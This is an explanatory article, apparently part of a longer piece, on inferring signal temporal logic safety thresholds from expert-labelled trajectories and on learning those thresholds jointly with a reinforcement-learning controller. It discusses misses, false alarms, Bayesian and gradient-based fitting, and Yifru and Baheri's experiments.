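# How many labelled incidents it takes to verify a learned controller's safety specification

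## What is a learned safety specification, and what would it mean to verify one?

A safety specification is a precise rule that every run of a machine either satisfies or violates. In most engineering, people write the rule first, and testers then check the machine against it. For a learned safety specification, an expert marks recorded runs of the machine as safe or unsafe, and an algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces the expert's verdicts. The machine here is a controller (also called a policy), a system trained by machine learning that chooses actions from what it observes.

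A small delivery vehicle might drive itself around a works yard, where it is dangerous above some unknown speed. Each drive leaves a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions. For now, speed is the only part of the state that matters. A safety officer watches the replay and labels the whole trajectory safe or unsafe. An incident is a trajectory labelled unsafe, whether or not anyone got hurt. Suppose that of five labelled drives, three with peak speeds of 6, 7 and 8 metres per second were safe, and two with peaks of 10 and 12 were incidents. What speed limit follows from these labels, and how far should an auditor trust it?

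### From a rule to a template

A computer can check a limit only if it is written in a formal language. For quantities that vary over time, the usual choice is signal temporal logic (STL). Maler and Ničković describe themselves as its inventors in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*. An STL rule combines comparisons such as "speed at most 9" with operators that refer to time. "Always" requires the comparison to hold at every moment of a stated interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once in the interval. The operators can be nested. In Maler and Ničković's example, a signal's magnitude must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger fires, the magnitude must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The vehicle's rule is simply "always, speed at most 9".

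Besides a yes or no, STL gives a number, the robustness, for how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the rule. At a single moment, the robustness of "speed at most $c$" is $c$ minus the speed, by the definitions in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). "Always" then takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum, because, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) puts it, the operators amount to a long "and" and a long "or" along the time axis. For the speed rule this gives

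$$\rho = \min_t \,(c - v(t)) = c - \max_t v(t),$$

which is $c$ minus the peak speed. The margin is smallest when the vehicle is fastest, so one moment decides the score of the whole drive. (With "eventually" in place of "always" the score would be $c$ minus the lowest speed, and any drive that began at a standstill would pass.)

A trajectory with positive robustness satisfies the rule, and one with negative robustness violates it. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this as a theorem. When robustness is exactly zero, whether the trajectory passes depends on the rule's wording. For example, a peak of 9 satisfies "at most 9". Robustness measures the distance to the written limit, so a drive with a robustness of 1 is safe by a metre per second only if 9 is the right limit.

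Replacing the 9 in "always, speed at most 9" with a parameter $c$ gives a template, which is a specification with a fixed form and an unspecified threshold. *Parametric identification of temporal properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) shows how to find the parameter values that make a formula true of a recorded signal, where parameters can stand for times as well as magnitudes. For the speed template and a single drive, these are all values of $c$ at or above the peak speed. Raising $c$ can only make the rule easier to satisfy, a property that Asarin and colleagues call positive polarity. Later methods build templates the same way in related logics. For example, *ILCL* (2025) replaces the constant in each elementary comparison with a learnable parameter.

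Labels narrow the choice of formula. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) defines a formula as consistent with a set of examples when every positive example satisfies it and no negative example does. Here is how two candidate limits classify the officer's five drives.

| Peak speed (m/s) | Officer's label | Robustness if $c = 9$ | Robustness if $c = 11$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
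| 6 | safe | +3 | +5 |
| 7 | safe | +2 | +4 |
| 8 | safe | +1 | +3 |
| 10 | unsafe | −1 | +1 |
| 12 | unsafe | −3 | −1 |

A limit of 9 classifies all five correctly. A limit of 11 lets an incident through. The consistent thresholds are all the values from 8 up to, but not including, 10, and the five labels give no reason to prefer one of them to another. Suppose the officer would in fact start to object at 8.5. Then 9.5 is a lax threshold, because it lets some unsafe drives pass, and 8 is a strict one, because it rejects some safe drives. Both fit the data perfectly. (How an algorithm picks a value, especially with many blanks at once, is a matter for the next section.)

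### Why the number is missing in the first place

It may seem odd that an expert who can label a drive cannot simply state the limit. But recognising an unacceptable drive and defining one are different skills. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Anyone can measure the time spent outside the lane. Yet the same departure may be fine at low speed around an obstacle and unacceptable on a clear road at high speed, so a fixed tolerance is brittle, while a person watching the replay can still accept or reject it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, make a similar point about aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes: a formula that covered them all would have to take account of every other road user in the scene. (The lane example cuts against templates too,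 since a limit that moves with the circumstances is not one number.)

Past accidents are the other obvious source, but there are usually few of them. Neider and Roy observe that in domains such as autonomous vehicles and medical devices, collecting examples of undesired behaviour may be infeasible or may endanger people. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, add that experts are not always available and may have a limited view of a changing environment, so the limits they write by hand can be too cautious or miss a risk. The auditor therefore tends to have many uneventful drives, a few incidents, and little of an expert's time.

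### Three things an auditor might be checking

"The specification has been verified" can mean any of the following, and they need different evidence.

- The thresholds fit the labels: the rule gives every labelled trajectory the verdict that the expert gave it.
- The rule captures what the expert means by safe: it would also agree with the expert about trajectories the expert has not yet seen.
- The controller obeys the rule: the trajectories it produces in use satisfy the specification.

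Arithmetic can show that a learned rule fits its labels, but not that the rule matches what the labeller meant. Yifru and Baheri ran an experiment close to the vehicle example, using a simulated two-dimensional robot called Half Cheetah that earns reward for running fast. Their template was "always not faster than $u_{max}$", with the value of $u_{max}$ to be learned. The true limit in the simulator was 3.2096 and the learned one was 3.3521, about 4% too high. Yet the learned rule made no errors on the labelled set, which is possible only if none of those runs had a peak speed between the two values. A run that peaked at 3.3 would be an incident under the true limit but would pass under the learned one.

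In Yifru and Baheri's experiment, the labels came from a program that applied the true rule, standing in for a human expert. The experiment could therefore test whether the method recovers the right number, but not whether a person's idea of safe running has the form of a speed limit at all. If it doesn't, the template is wrong, which is a separate failure that a later section covers.

A correct rule can also fit the labels badly. Suppose the officer mistakenly marks a drive with a peak speed of 7.5 as unsafe. The correct limit of 8.5 now disagrees with that label, and no other speed limit fits all six labels either, because a drive with a peak of 8 is labelled safe. An auditor who required a perfect fit would reject the correct rule.

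Obedience is a separate property, which concerns whether the controller follows the rule it is given. As a benchmark, Yifru and Baheri also trained controllers under the true limits, with a permitted total of zero violations. At the end of training, the Half Cheetah controllers still averaged 1.67 violations per episode, and controllers in two navigation tasks averaged 1.41 and 4.9. The rule was correct, but training did not fully enforce it. The yard vehicle could fail in the opposite way, by obeying a wrong rule. With a governor that never lets it exceed 9.5, it would obey the rule "at most 9.5" on every drive, including the drives at 9 that the officer objects to.

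*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, treats the safety specification and the verifier that checks the system against it as separate components. If the specification doesn't correctly describe what is safe, even a flawless proof that the system meets it doesn't show that the system is safe.

An auditor cannot verify a learned rule just by reading it, although one attraction of STL is supposed to be that people can check its rules this way. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom already knew formal methods, to judge whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it finish its task in a capture-the-flag game on a grid. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and they leaned towards approval, which made them worse at judging invalid specifications.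 "Always, speed at most 9" is far easier to read than those specifications, but reading it doesn't show whether the limit should have been 8.5. The auditor needs a fresh test set to find that out, meaning labelled trajectories that played no part in choosing the rule.

### Misses and false alarms

A specification can disagree with the expert in two directions. The miss rate is the share of incidents that it wrongly accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe trajectories that it wrongly rejects:

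$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{incidents accepted}}{\text{all incidents}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{safe trajectories rejected}}{\text{all safe trajectories}}.$$

In the speed template the two pull against each other. Raising $c$ can add misses and remove false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse. (Readers who go to Yifru and Baheri's paper will find misses under the name "false positives", because a missed incident has positive robustness.)

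A single overall error rate hides the difference between misses and false alarms. The loss function that Neider and Roy give for noisy data divides the number of misclassified examples by the total number of examples. If 1,000 drives include 10 incidents, a rule that accepts every drive has an error rate of 1% but a miss rate of 100%. Yifru and Baheri avoid this by averaging the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which would give that rule a score of 50%. However, the average still gives a percentage point of misses the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms.

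Safety work generally has reason to treat a missed incident as worse than a false alarm. A false alarm slows the vehicle or takes an hour of the officer's time, and that hour tends to expose the mistake. After a missed incident, the system goes into service certified, and nothing prompts anyone to look again. The choice of rule depends on how many false alarms a miss is considered to be worth. Suppose that, among those 1,000 drives, one rule misses 1 of the 10 incidents and rejects 50 safe drives, while another misses 5 and rejects 10. The second makes far fewer errors in total, 15 against 51, but it misses four more incidents to avoid 40 false alarms. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose the first. Avoiding misses can't be the only aim, because a limit of zero would miss nothing but would never let the vehicle drive.

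The miss rate's denominator includes only the 10 incidents, so the other 990 labels add nothing to the estimate, however much they cost to collect.

### What a guarantee would state

A finite batch of labels cannot show that a rule will never disagree with the expert about a future drive, unless one makes strong assumptions about what those drives can look like. Statistics can offer a weaker guarantee, typically that the error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerance, ε, is the largest error rate the auditor will accept, and the failure probability, δ, is the chance that the guarantee is wrong.

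With ε at 5% and δ at 1%, for instance, the auditor asserts that the rule misjudges no more than one drive in twenty, and accepts a 1% risk of asserting this falsely because the labelled drives happened to be an unrepresentative batch. So δ describes the luck of the sample, and has nothing to do with how often the vehicle goes wrong. It also matters which error rate ε bounds. An overall error rate of 5% is compatible with missing every incident if incidents make up less than 5% of drives, so a guarantee meant to protect people should put its ε on the miss rate. (The letters vary between papers: δ in Yifru and Baheri is the share of safe runs at which their training stops, 90% in the speed task.)

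Finally, every error rate depends on the mix of trajectories it is measured over, and the mix that matters is the operating distribution, meaning the trajectories the controller will produce in use. Low and colleagues need a similar condition for their own method, whose learned estimate of safety has to be accurate on the trajectories that the current policy generates. In the yard, if the learned limit is 9 and the officer's real limit is 8.5, the rule misjudges only drives that peak between the two. If the present controller rarely peaks in that range, the rule will look excellent on any sample of its drives. But a controller retrained to go as fast as the rule allows may cruise at 8.9, and then nearly every drive will be an incident that the rule accepts.

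## How are unknown thresholds inferred from labelled trajectories?

Suppose the safety officer labels six drives of a second, slower vehicle. The three safe drives had peak speeds of 2.1, 2.8 and 3.0 metres per second, and the three incidents had peak speeds of 3.4, 3.9 and 4.4. The template is again "always, speed at most $c$". $c$ must be at least 3.0 to accept every safe drive and below 3.4 to reject every incident, so the consistent thresholds are the values from 3.0 up to, but not including, 3.4. With a single threshold, sorting the peaks is enough to find this range, without an optimiser.

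The value chosen within that interval affects only drives that peak inside it. Suppose four new drives peak at 3.05, 3.15, 3.25 and 3.35. The table shows how many mistakes the rule makes on them for two possible values of the officer's real limit.

| Chosen limit | Mistakes if the real limit is 3.1 | Mistakes if the real limit is 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 (bottom) | 1 false alarm | 3 false alarms |
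| 3.2 (middle) | 1 miss | 1 false alarm |
| 3.39 (top) | 3 misses | 1 miss |

If the officer's rule really is a speed limit and the labels are right, a limit set at the bottom of the interval cannot cause a miss. The officer passed a drive at 3.0, so the real limit is at least 3.0, and every incident peaks above it. With a limit just under 3.4, practically all mistakes are misses. A limit in the middle can err either way, but it is never more than 0.2 from the real limit.

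### Validity domains

A trajectory's validity domain, as Asarin and colleagues define it, is the set of threshold values for which the trajectory satisfies the formula. If several trajectories must all satisfy the formula, the threshold must lie in the intersection of their domains. Asarin and colleagues considered only trajectories that should satisfy the formula. When the data also include incidents, the threshold must also lie outside the domain of every incident. In the example, the safe drives require $c \geq 3.0$ and the incidents require $c < 3.4$.

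Raising the speed threshold only loosens the rule, so a drive that passes at 3.2 also passes at 3.3 and at 100. Because the threshold is monotone in this way, a program can find the edge of a domain by repeated halving instead of trying every value. Not every template is monotone, and Jin, Donzé and colleagues prove in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2015) that no algorithm can decide for every template whether it is. However, an automated solver settled each of their four sample formulas in under 0.2 seconds.

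With two thresholds, the edge of the domain becomes a curve. Suppose the template is "speed never stays above $c$ for longer than $s$ seconds", and a safe drive never exceeds 3.4, spends at most 2 seconds at a stretch above 3.2, and at most 5 seconds at a stretch above 3.0. The drive only just satisfies the template when $(c, s)$ is (3.4, 0), (3.2, 2) or (3.0, 5), and it still satisfies the template if either threshold is raised from there. The curve through these pairs is a Pareto front, along which one threshold can only be lowered by raising the other. The chosen pair must lie on or above the curve of each safe drive and below the curve of each incident. The consistent pairs lie between the curves, and there is usually no single strictest pair among them.

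Computing such a domain exactly is possible but quickly becomes impractical. For a signal sampled at $k$ instants and joined up by straight lines, Asarin and colleagues show that the domain is a combination of linear inequalities. Their procedure starts with inequalities for each straight piece. It then has to remove the time variable, because "always" and "eventually" are statements about all times or about some time. The elimination method they consider pairs inequalities that bound the variable from below with those that bound it from above, so each removal can square the number of inequalities. With $m$ nested operators the total can reach

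$$k^{2^m}.$$

For 16 samples and three nested operators, the worst case is $16^8$, or about four billion, inequalities. The test formula required a signal that rises above a threshold to fall back below it and stay there, with the threshold and two time limits unknown. With 16 samples, the procedure took 84 seconds and produced 37,709 inequalities, far fewer than the worst case, but with 32 samples it had not finished after ten minutes.

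Asarin and colleagues therefore also approximate the boundary by testing individual points. If a point passes, every larger point passes too, and if it fails, every smaller point fails. After a few tests, only a strip between the two regions remains uncertain, so they test further points there. Each test takes time proportional to the number of samples, and they used this method to map the boundary of the same three-threshold formula on all 1,024 samples of the signal. The number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of thresholds, because there is more boundary to cover. At a resolution of 1% of each range, a boundary with two thresholds is a curve that takes about 100 points, and one with three is a surface that takes about 10,000. *Efficient Parametric Identification for STL* gives a later algorithm that avoids both the elimination and the search by working through the formula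 piece by piece and tracking how the set of valid values changes over time.

### Searching by the number of mistakes

Most methods score candidate values and search for the best score instead of mapping the whole set of values consistent with the labels. This works even when no value fits every label. Yifru and Baheri minimise the balanced misclassification rate, $f$, which is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

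On the six drives, a limit of 2.9 wrongly rejects one safe drive out of three, so $f = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tfrac{1}{3} + 0) = \tfrac{1}{6}$. A limit of 2.5 rejects two and scores $\tfrac{1}{3}$. A limit of 3.5 lets one incident through and scores $\tfrac{1}{6}$. Every consistent limit scores zero. (So does 3.4 exactly, because Yifru and Baheri count an incident as missed only if its robustness is positive. "At most 3.4" nevertheless accepts the incident that peaked at 3.4.)

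The score changes only when $c$ crosses one of the recorded peaks. Between peaks it is flat, so an optimiser that follows slopes has nothing to follow. Kong, Jones and colleagues, in *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data*, replace the count of misclassified signals with a loss based on robustness for this reason. (Their method also learns the form of the rule, which is a matter for a later section.)

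Yifru and Baheri keep the count and use Bayesian optimisation, which needs no slopes. The optimiser scores a few candidates and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that gives every untried value a predicted score and an uncertainty. From the model it computes the expected improvement of each untried value $p$,

$$EI(p) = \mathbb{E}\,[\max(0,\; f_{min} - f(p))],$$

where $f_{min}$ is the best score so far. Values with a low predicted score have a high expected improvement, and so do values about which the model is very uncertain. The optimiser scores the most promising candidate, updates the model and repeats.

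The user supplies a template and two sets of labelled trajectories, and gets back one number for each blank. Nothing in the output reveals how wide the range of equally good answers was. Once some candidate has scored zero, no other can beat it, because an error rate cannot be negative. Which consistent value the search returns then depends on the starting candidates, the random seed and the settings of the statistical model, none of which has anything to do with safety. The Half Cheetah limit that came out 4% too high with no errors on the labels is a case of this, since the true limit would have scored exactly the same. (That search took place inside a loop that also trained the controller, the subject of the next section.)

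When there are few incidents, each miss also changes the score sharply. With 3 incidents and 100 safe drives, one miss adds $\tfrac{1}{6}$ to the score and one false alarm adds $\tfrac{1}{200}$, so the optimiser will add up to 33 false alarms to avoid one miss. That ratio may be reasonable for a safety rule, but here it comes from the number of drives of each kind in the dataset. With 30 incidents and the same 100 safe drives, the optimiser would add at most three false alarms to avoid a miss.

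### Following the slope of robustness

Robustness provides the slope that a count of mistakes lacks. In the speed template, raising $c$ by 0.1 raises the robustness of every drive by 0.1. For complicated templates, the slope is harder to work out by hand. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) introduces STLCG, a tool that breaks any STL robustness formula into a graph of elementary operations. Standard machine-learning software can then use the chain rule to calculate the derivatives, including those for the thresholds. Fitting thresholds is one of the applications described in the paper.

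The search also needs a loss that connects robustness to the labels. For planning a robot's path, Leung and colleagues use the penalty $\max(0, m - \rho)$, which is zero once the robustness $\rho$ reaches a chosen margin $m$. The same penalty works for safe drives, and its mirror image works for incidents:

$$L(c) = \sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\, m - \rho) \;+\; \sum_{\text{incidents}} \max(0,\, m + \rho).$$

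Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the search starts at $c = 2.5$, moving $c$ by 0.1 for each unit of the loss's slope. The safe drives at 2.8 and 3.0 both fall short of the margin, so the slope is −2 and $c$ rises to 2.7, then to 2.9. After that, only the drive at 3.0 falls short, and $c$ rises in smaller steps to 3.1, where the loss reaches zero and the search stops. A search that starts at 3.8 moves down and stops at 3.3. Both results satisfy the margin, and they differ only because the searches started at different points.

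The margin has narrowed the arbitrary interval, from 0.4 wide to 0.2, without removing it. A margin of exactly 0.2, half the gap between the fastest safe drive and the slowest incident, leaves only $c = 3.2$. It may seem that a larger margin would be safer still, but no limit can satisfy one. With a margin of 0.3, the safe drive at 3.0 pulls the limit up exactly as hard as the incident at 3.4 pulls it down, and the loss is flat again from 3.1 to 3.3. (Squaring the penalties restores a single minimum at 3.2.)

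A margin replaces an accidental choice of threshold with an explicit preference for one far from the labelled drives on both sides. It adds no evidence about the officer's limit. It also treats both sides alike, which is questionable when a miss is worse than a false alarm.

Gradient search also has difficulty with the minimum and maximum operations that STL depends on. Only the moment that determines the robustness has a non-zero derivative, and many derivatives can vanish in a nested formula. Leung and colleagues therefore offer two smooth approximations, a weighted average and a log-sum-exp formula, which both become more exact as a parameter $\beta$ grows. For recorded speeds of 1, 2 and 3 with $\beta = 1$, the weighted average understates the peak at about 2.58, while the log-sum-exp overstates it at about 3.41. A limit fitted to understated peaks will be too strict under the exact rule,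 and one fitted to overstated peaks will be too lax. Leung and colleagues suggest adjusting $\beta$ during the search. At $\beta = 10$ both approximations are within 0.001 of the true peak in this example, so the error is avoidable, but an auditor should still recompute the final verdicts with the exact formula.

STLCG is also slow on long recordings because it processes them one time step at a time. *STLCG++* (2025) instead uses masking, a technique from transformer networks, to evaluate them more efficiently.

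### When there are only safe trajectories

Without the three incidents, every limit from 3.0 upwards is consistent with the data. Robustness is then a bad guide for choosing a limit, because it always increases as the limit rises. *TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues) illustrates this with a template for a car that starts to turn and must slow to some speed $\alpha$ within six seconds. In the example trace, the car slows to 8. Robustness is 0 when $\alpha$ is 8 and 992 when $\alpha$ is 1,000, even though a limit of 1,000 forbids almost nothing.

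Their remedy is to look for a tight rule, one that accepts every recorded trajectory but would reject at least one if the thresholds moved by a small amount. One could minimise the absolute value of the robustness, but this has a sharp corner at the optimum, which troubles gradient methods. A near-optimal answer could also sit slightly on the wrong side and reject a safe trajectory. Jha and colleagues instead score a single comparison with robustness $r$ by

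$$\theta(r) = \frac{1}{r + e^{-\beta r}} - e^{-r}.$$

This score is negative for any violation and zero when $r = 0$. With $\beta = 10$, it peaks at about 2.2 near $r = 0.24$, then falls to 0.63 at $r = 1$ and to about 0.001 at $r = 992$. Maximising it places the threshold just inside the region where the data satisfy the rule, and a larger $\beta$ moves the peak closer to the edge of that region. For several trajectories, the method maximises the lowest score among them. It infers unknown time limits similarly, using factors that favour long intervals for "always" and short ones for "eventually".

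The search is fast because the score is smooth. On a synthetic signal with templates of 2 to 24 thresholds, Jha and colleagues found gradient search 30 to 100 times faster than a gradient-free method, which did not finish within an hour on templates with more than 18 thresholds. The fit was also close, with leftover robustness between 0.02 and 0.12. They also applied the tool to 221 seconds of data from an instrumented car driven in the San Francisco Bay Area and inferred that speed was at most 22.01 whenever the steering angle exceeded 0.2 in either direction.

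The limit of 22.01 reflects how that car was driven, and nothing in the data shows that 23 would have been dangerous. On the yard's three safe drives, the same approach would put the limit slightly above 3.0. If the officer had recorded only the drives at 2.1 and 2.8, the limit would be close to 2.8, even though the officer's opinion about speed would be the same. When the recorded drives stay well below the real limit, a tight rule is strict and will raise false alarms on acceptable drives that are faster than any on record. With several thresholds, there is also more than one tight answer, and Jha and colleagues leave it to future work to let users choose which threshold to tighten first.

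### Using a simulator to generate the trajectories

All the searches so far work on a fixed set of recordings, which Bartocci, Mateis and Nesterini call passive mining in their survey of the field. In active mining, the algorithm uses the system or a model of it to produce new behaviour. Jin and colleagues' method is of this kind. It takes a simulator and a template, and needs no expert labels. It runs as follows:

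1. Simulate the system once and record the trajectory.
2. Find the tightest thresholds that accept every trajectory recorded so far. If the template is monotone, halve the range of each threshold in turn.
3. Search for an input that makes the simulated system break this candidate rule, by minimising the robustness from many random starting points.
4. If the search finds such a counterexample, add it to the recordings and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and output the rule.

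Suppose the simulated yard vehicle first peaks at 2.1. The candidate limit is then about 2.1. The search next finds a drive at 3.6, so the limit rises to 3.6, and this repeats until the limit reaches the fastest speed the vehicle can manage. If that is 4.4, the mined rule is "at most 4.4", and all three of the officer's incidents satisfy it, because the loop raises the limit to allow whatever the system does. The same thing happens in Jin and colleagues' own example, where a model of a car with an automatic transmission broke a requirement to stay at or below 120 miles per hour, and mining returned a limit of 155.5. A mined limit describes what the controller does and helps show whether it would stay within a given limit, but it is not evidence about where the limit should be.

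Even as a description of the controller, the mined rule depends on the user's choices, such as which parameter to tighten first. One template stated that the car could not reach 100 miles per hour within a certain time while its engine stayed below a certain speed. Tightening the time first gave a limit of 12.2 seconds, while tightening the engine speed first gave 49.9 seconds. Both answers are tight, but they lie at different points on the same boundary.

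The more serious weakness is in step 3, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that there is none. Jin and colleagues mined the shortest time that the transmission stays in second gear. Gears are whole numbers, so small changes to the input usually leave the robustness unchanged, and the search gets stuck. The mined minimum was 1.05 seconds with 5 random starting points, 0.137 seconds with 100, and 0.059 seconds with 1,000, so the first estimate was about 18 times as long as the last.

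The searches also take many simulations. For the speed and engine limits, the number rose from 120 to 2,362 as Jin and colleagues gave the search more input parameters and starting points, with the same result each time. One requirement for an industrial diesel engine controller took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. But simulated runs use computing time instead of an expert's attention, and they can expose faults that nobody was looking for. A search for how quickly the engine's intake pressure settles revealed oscillations that the designers had not expected, caused by a wrong value in a lookup table.

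### Choosing a value on purpose

When an expert has supplied both safe drives and incidents, the labels restrict the threshold to an interval, and the auditor has to choose a value within it. Asarin and colleagues remark that values deep inside a validity domain may be safer because the data then satisfy the rule more robustly, but that such values make the rule less tight. Their remark concerns rules that describe observed behaviour, where the danger is that the next observation breaks the rule. For a speed limit, a value deep inside the validity domain of the safe drives is a high limit, which is more dangerous than a low one.

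If the auditor can say how many false alarms a miss is worth, the choice within the interval can follow from that. Call the number $w$. Suppose the officer's real limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 3.0 and 3.4, and that future drives peak evenly across that range. Raising $c$ slightly then removes false alarms if the real limit is above $c$, and adds misses if it is below. The best value balances the two, when $w$ times the probability that the real limit is below $c$ equals the probability that it is above. This gives

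$$c = 3.0 + \frac{0.4}{1 + w}.$$

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the answer is the midpoint, 3.2. If a miss is ten times as bad, it is about 3.04. The even spread is an assumption, which anyone who knows the vehicle's usual speeds should replace. As $w$ grows, the answer approaches 3.0, the only choice that causes no misses whatever the spread.

With several thresholds, the strict choice is harder to write down. In the template with a speed $c$ and a grace period $s$, one consistent pair may reject brief bursts of high speed while another rejects long spells at moderate speed, so neither is stricter than the other. To exclude misses, an auditor would have to accept a new drive only if every consistent pair accepts it. This policy avoids misses as long as the officer's real pair is among the consistent ones, but it may be impossible to express as a single pair.

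## What happens when the thresholds and the controller are learned together?

An officer with only six labelled drives can get more by training a controller under the current best guess at the limit, labelling the drives it produces, and fitting the limit again. Yifru and Baheri built and tested this loop in 2024. It is an early result: they knew of no other work that learned a temporal-logic rule and a constrained controller together. (The IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems published the paper as *Concurrent Learning of Control Policy and Unknown Safety Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and Yifru's master's thesis, *Joint Learning of Unknown Safety Constraints and Control Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the same method.)

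### One round of the loop

The user starts with a template, ten safe runs and ten unsafe ones. Each round then has four steps:

1. Fit the thresholds to all the labelled runs so far, using Bayesian optimisation.
2. Train a controller to earn as much reward as it can under the fitted rule.
3. Run the trained controller 50 times and have the expert label each run. A run is safe only if every state in it is safe.
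4. Work out what share of the 50 runs was safe. If it reaches a stopping level chosen in advance, output the current thresholds and controller. Otherwise, add the 50 runs to the labelled data and go back to step 1.

Step 2 uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect reward. Every time step whose state breaks the fitted rule also adds 1 to a running cost. The training algorithm, a variant of a standard method called TD3, then looks for a solution to

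$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\lambda \geq 0} \; J^R - \lambda\,(J^C - d).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the controller's parameters, $J^R$ is its expected reward in an episode, $J^C$ is the expected number of time steps in violation, and $d$ is the number of such steps the user will tolerate. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a penalty, in units of reward, for each time step in violation. Suppose that driving faster would earn the yard vehicle 10 more units of reward per episode but break the rule in 4 time steps. Driving faster would then give a net gain of 6 units if $\lambda = 1$ and a net loss of 2 if $\lambda = 3$.

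During training, the penalty per violation rises in proportion to $J^C - d$, so it keeps growing if the controller keeps breaking the rule. Yifru and Baheri set $d$ to zero, and because a count of violations can't be negative, the penalty in their experiments could rise but never fall. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't block them. That fits with the few violations per episode that remained even when they trained controllers under the true limits.

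Penalizing each time step separately works because all their templates have the form "always, not X", where a single state is enough to tell whether X holds. It would not work for the template "speed never stays above $c$ for longer than $s$ seconds", because whether a speed above $c$ breaks that rule depends on how long the vehicle has already been above $c$.

### How many labels and incidents the loop used

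Yifru and Baheri tried the loop on three simulated tasks. In the circle task, a simple wheeled robot earns reward for circling quickly near the edge of a round area, and must stay between two boundaries whose positions are unknown. In the goal task, the same robot drives to one target after another and must keep out of eight round hazards. The template specifies the number of hazards and their radius but not the two coordinates of each centre, so there are 16 unknowns. The third task is the Half Cheetah speed limit. The label counts in the table are based on 20 starting runs and 50 more per round.

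| Task | Unknown thresholds | Stopping level | Average rounds | Labels in total | Labels used for the final fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 2 | 90% | 9 | about 470 | about 420 |
| Goal | 16 | 75% | 17 | about 870 | about 820 |
| Half Cheetah | 1 | 90% | 6 | about 320 | about 270 |

The last two columns differ by 50 because the final batch is used only to decide whether to stop. The final thresholds were fitted before that batch existed.

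The stopping rule also gives a lower bound on the number of incidents, because every round except the last fell short of the stopping level. At a level of 90%, a round that falls short has at most 44 safe runs, and so at least 6 incidents. At 75%, it has at least 13. The final thresholds were therefore based on an average of at least 40 incidents in the Half Cheetah task, 58 in the circle task and 218 in the goal task, including the ten supplied at the start.

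That is a lot of incidents for an auditor who has only a handful, and the loop produced nearly all of them itself. They are harmless in a simulator, but in the yard each one would be a real drive above the real limit. Training would add many more, because every round in the paper's pseudocode includes a full training run, which took 1 million time steps in the circle and Half Cheetah tasks and 1.5 million in the goal task. So the loop can reduce the number of labels needed from an expert when a good simulator is available, but without one it is a poor way to reduce accidents.

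Yifru and Baheri argue that each batch of labelled runs adds information that the earlier batches lacked, because it comes from a new controller. That is plausible, but neither of their comparison methods tests whether the loop reduces the number of labels needed, since one trained controllers with no limit and the other with the true limit. A fairer test would label 420 runs from a single controller and measure how close the fitted boundaries came to the true ones. Yifru and Baheri also say they found by experiment that 50 labels per round were a manageable load for the expert. But the "expert" was a program that checked each run against the true formula, so this finding doesn't show that a person could manage that load.

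### The learned thresholds against the true ones

The learned limit for Half Cheetah was too lax (3.3521 against a true 3.2096), and the circle task also had errors. Its true rule kept the robot between −1.20 and 1.0, while the learned rule kept it between −0.93 and 1.064. The learned left boundary is therefore too strict by 0.27 and the right one too lax by 0.064, so the specification would raise false alarms on the left and miss incidents on the right.

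Results were worse on the goal task. The most accurate learned hazard centre was 0.03 from the true one, but another was off by 0.60, more than the hazard's radius of 0.4. According to the published coordinates, over four-fifths of that hazard, including its centre, lies outside every learned circle, so a controller could drive through its centre and still satisfy the learned rule.

Yifru and Baheri nevertheless report low balanced misclassification rates of 0.0 for Half Cheetah, 2.5% for the circle task and 5.3% for the goal task. Because the balanced rate averages the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, 2.5% could mean that the circle rule missed 5% of incidents and raised no false alarms, or that it missed no incidents and raised false alarms on 5% of non-incidents.

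For the misplaced hazard, part of the explanation may be that each label covers a whole run. If a run crosses that hazard and also enters one of the other learned circles, the learned rule rejects it because of the other circle, and the verdict counts as correct. Only a run that crosses the uncovered part of the hazard and enters none of the learned circles reveals the error.

Half Cheetah's perfect score depended on having no labelled runs that peaked between the true and learned limits, and the loop makes such runs scarce towards the end. It stops once at least 45 of the latest 50 runs are safe under the true formula, which here means they never exceeded 3.2096. The other runs, five at most, may have peaked between the two limits or far above both. If any peaked between them, their labels could have corrected the learned limit, but the loop stopped without using them. Refitting on the last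 batch would need no extra labels, but the reported limit would then differ from the one the controller was trained under.

It is also unclear whether the 0.0 was measured on a fresh test set. In their results, Yifru and Baheri describe the data only as a labelled dataset, which could include runs used to fit the limit.

### Which mistakes the loop corrects

Labels from the controller's own runs are better at correcting limits that are too lax than limits that are too strict. Suppose the second yard vehicle's real limit is 3.1 and the first fit gives 3.3. A controller that earns reward for speed will cruise just under 3.3. The officer will label most of its drives as incidents, so the next fitted limit will have to be lower.

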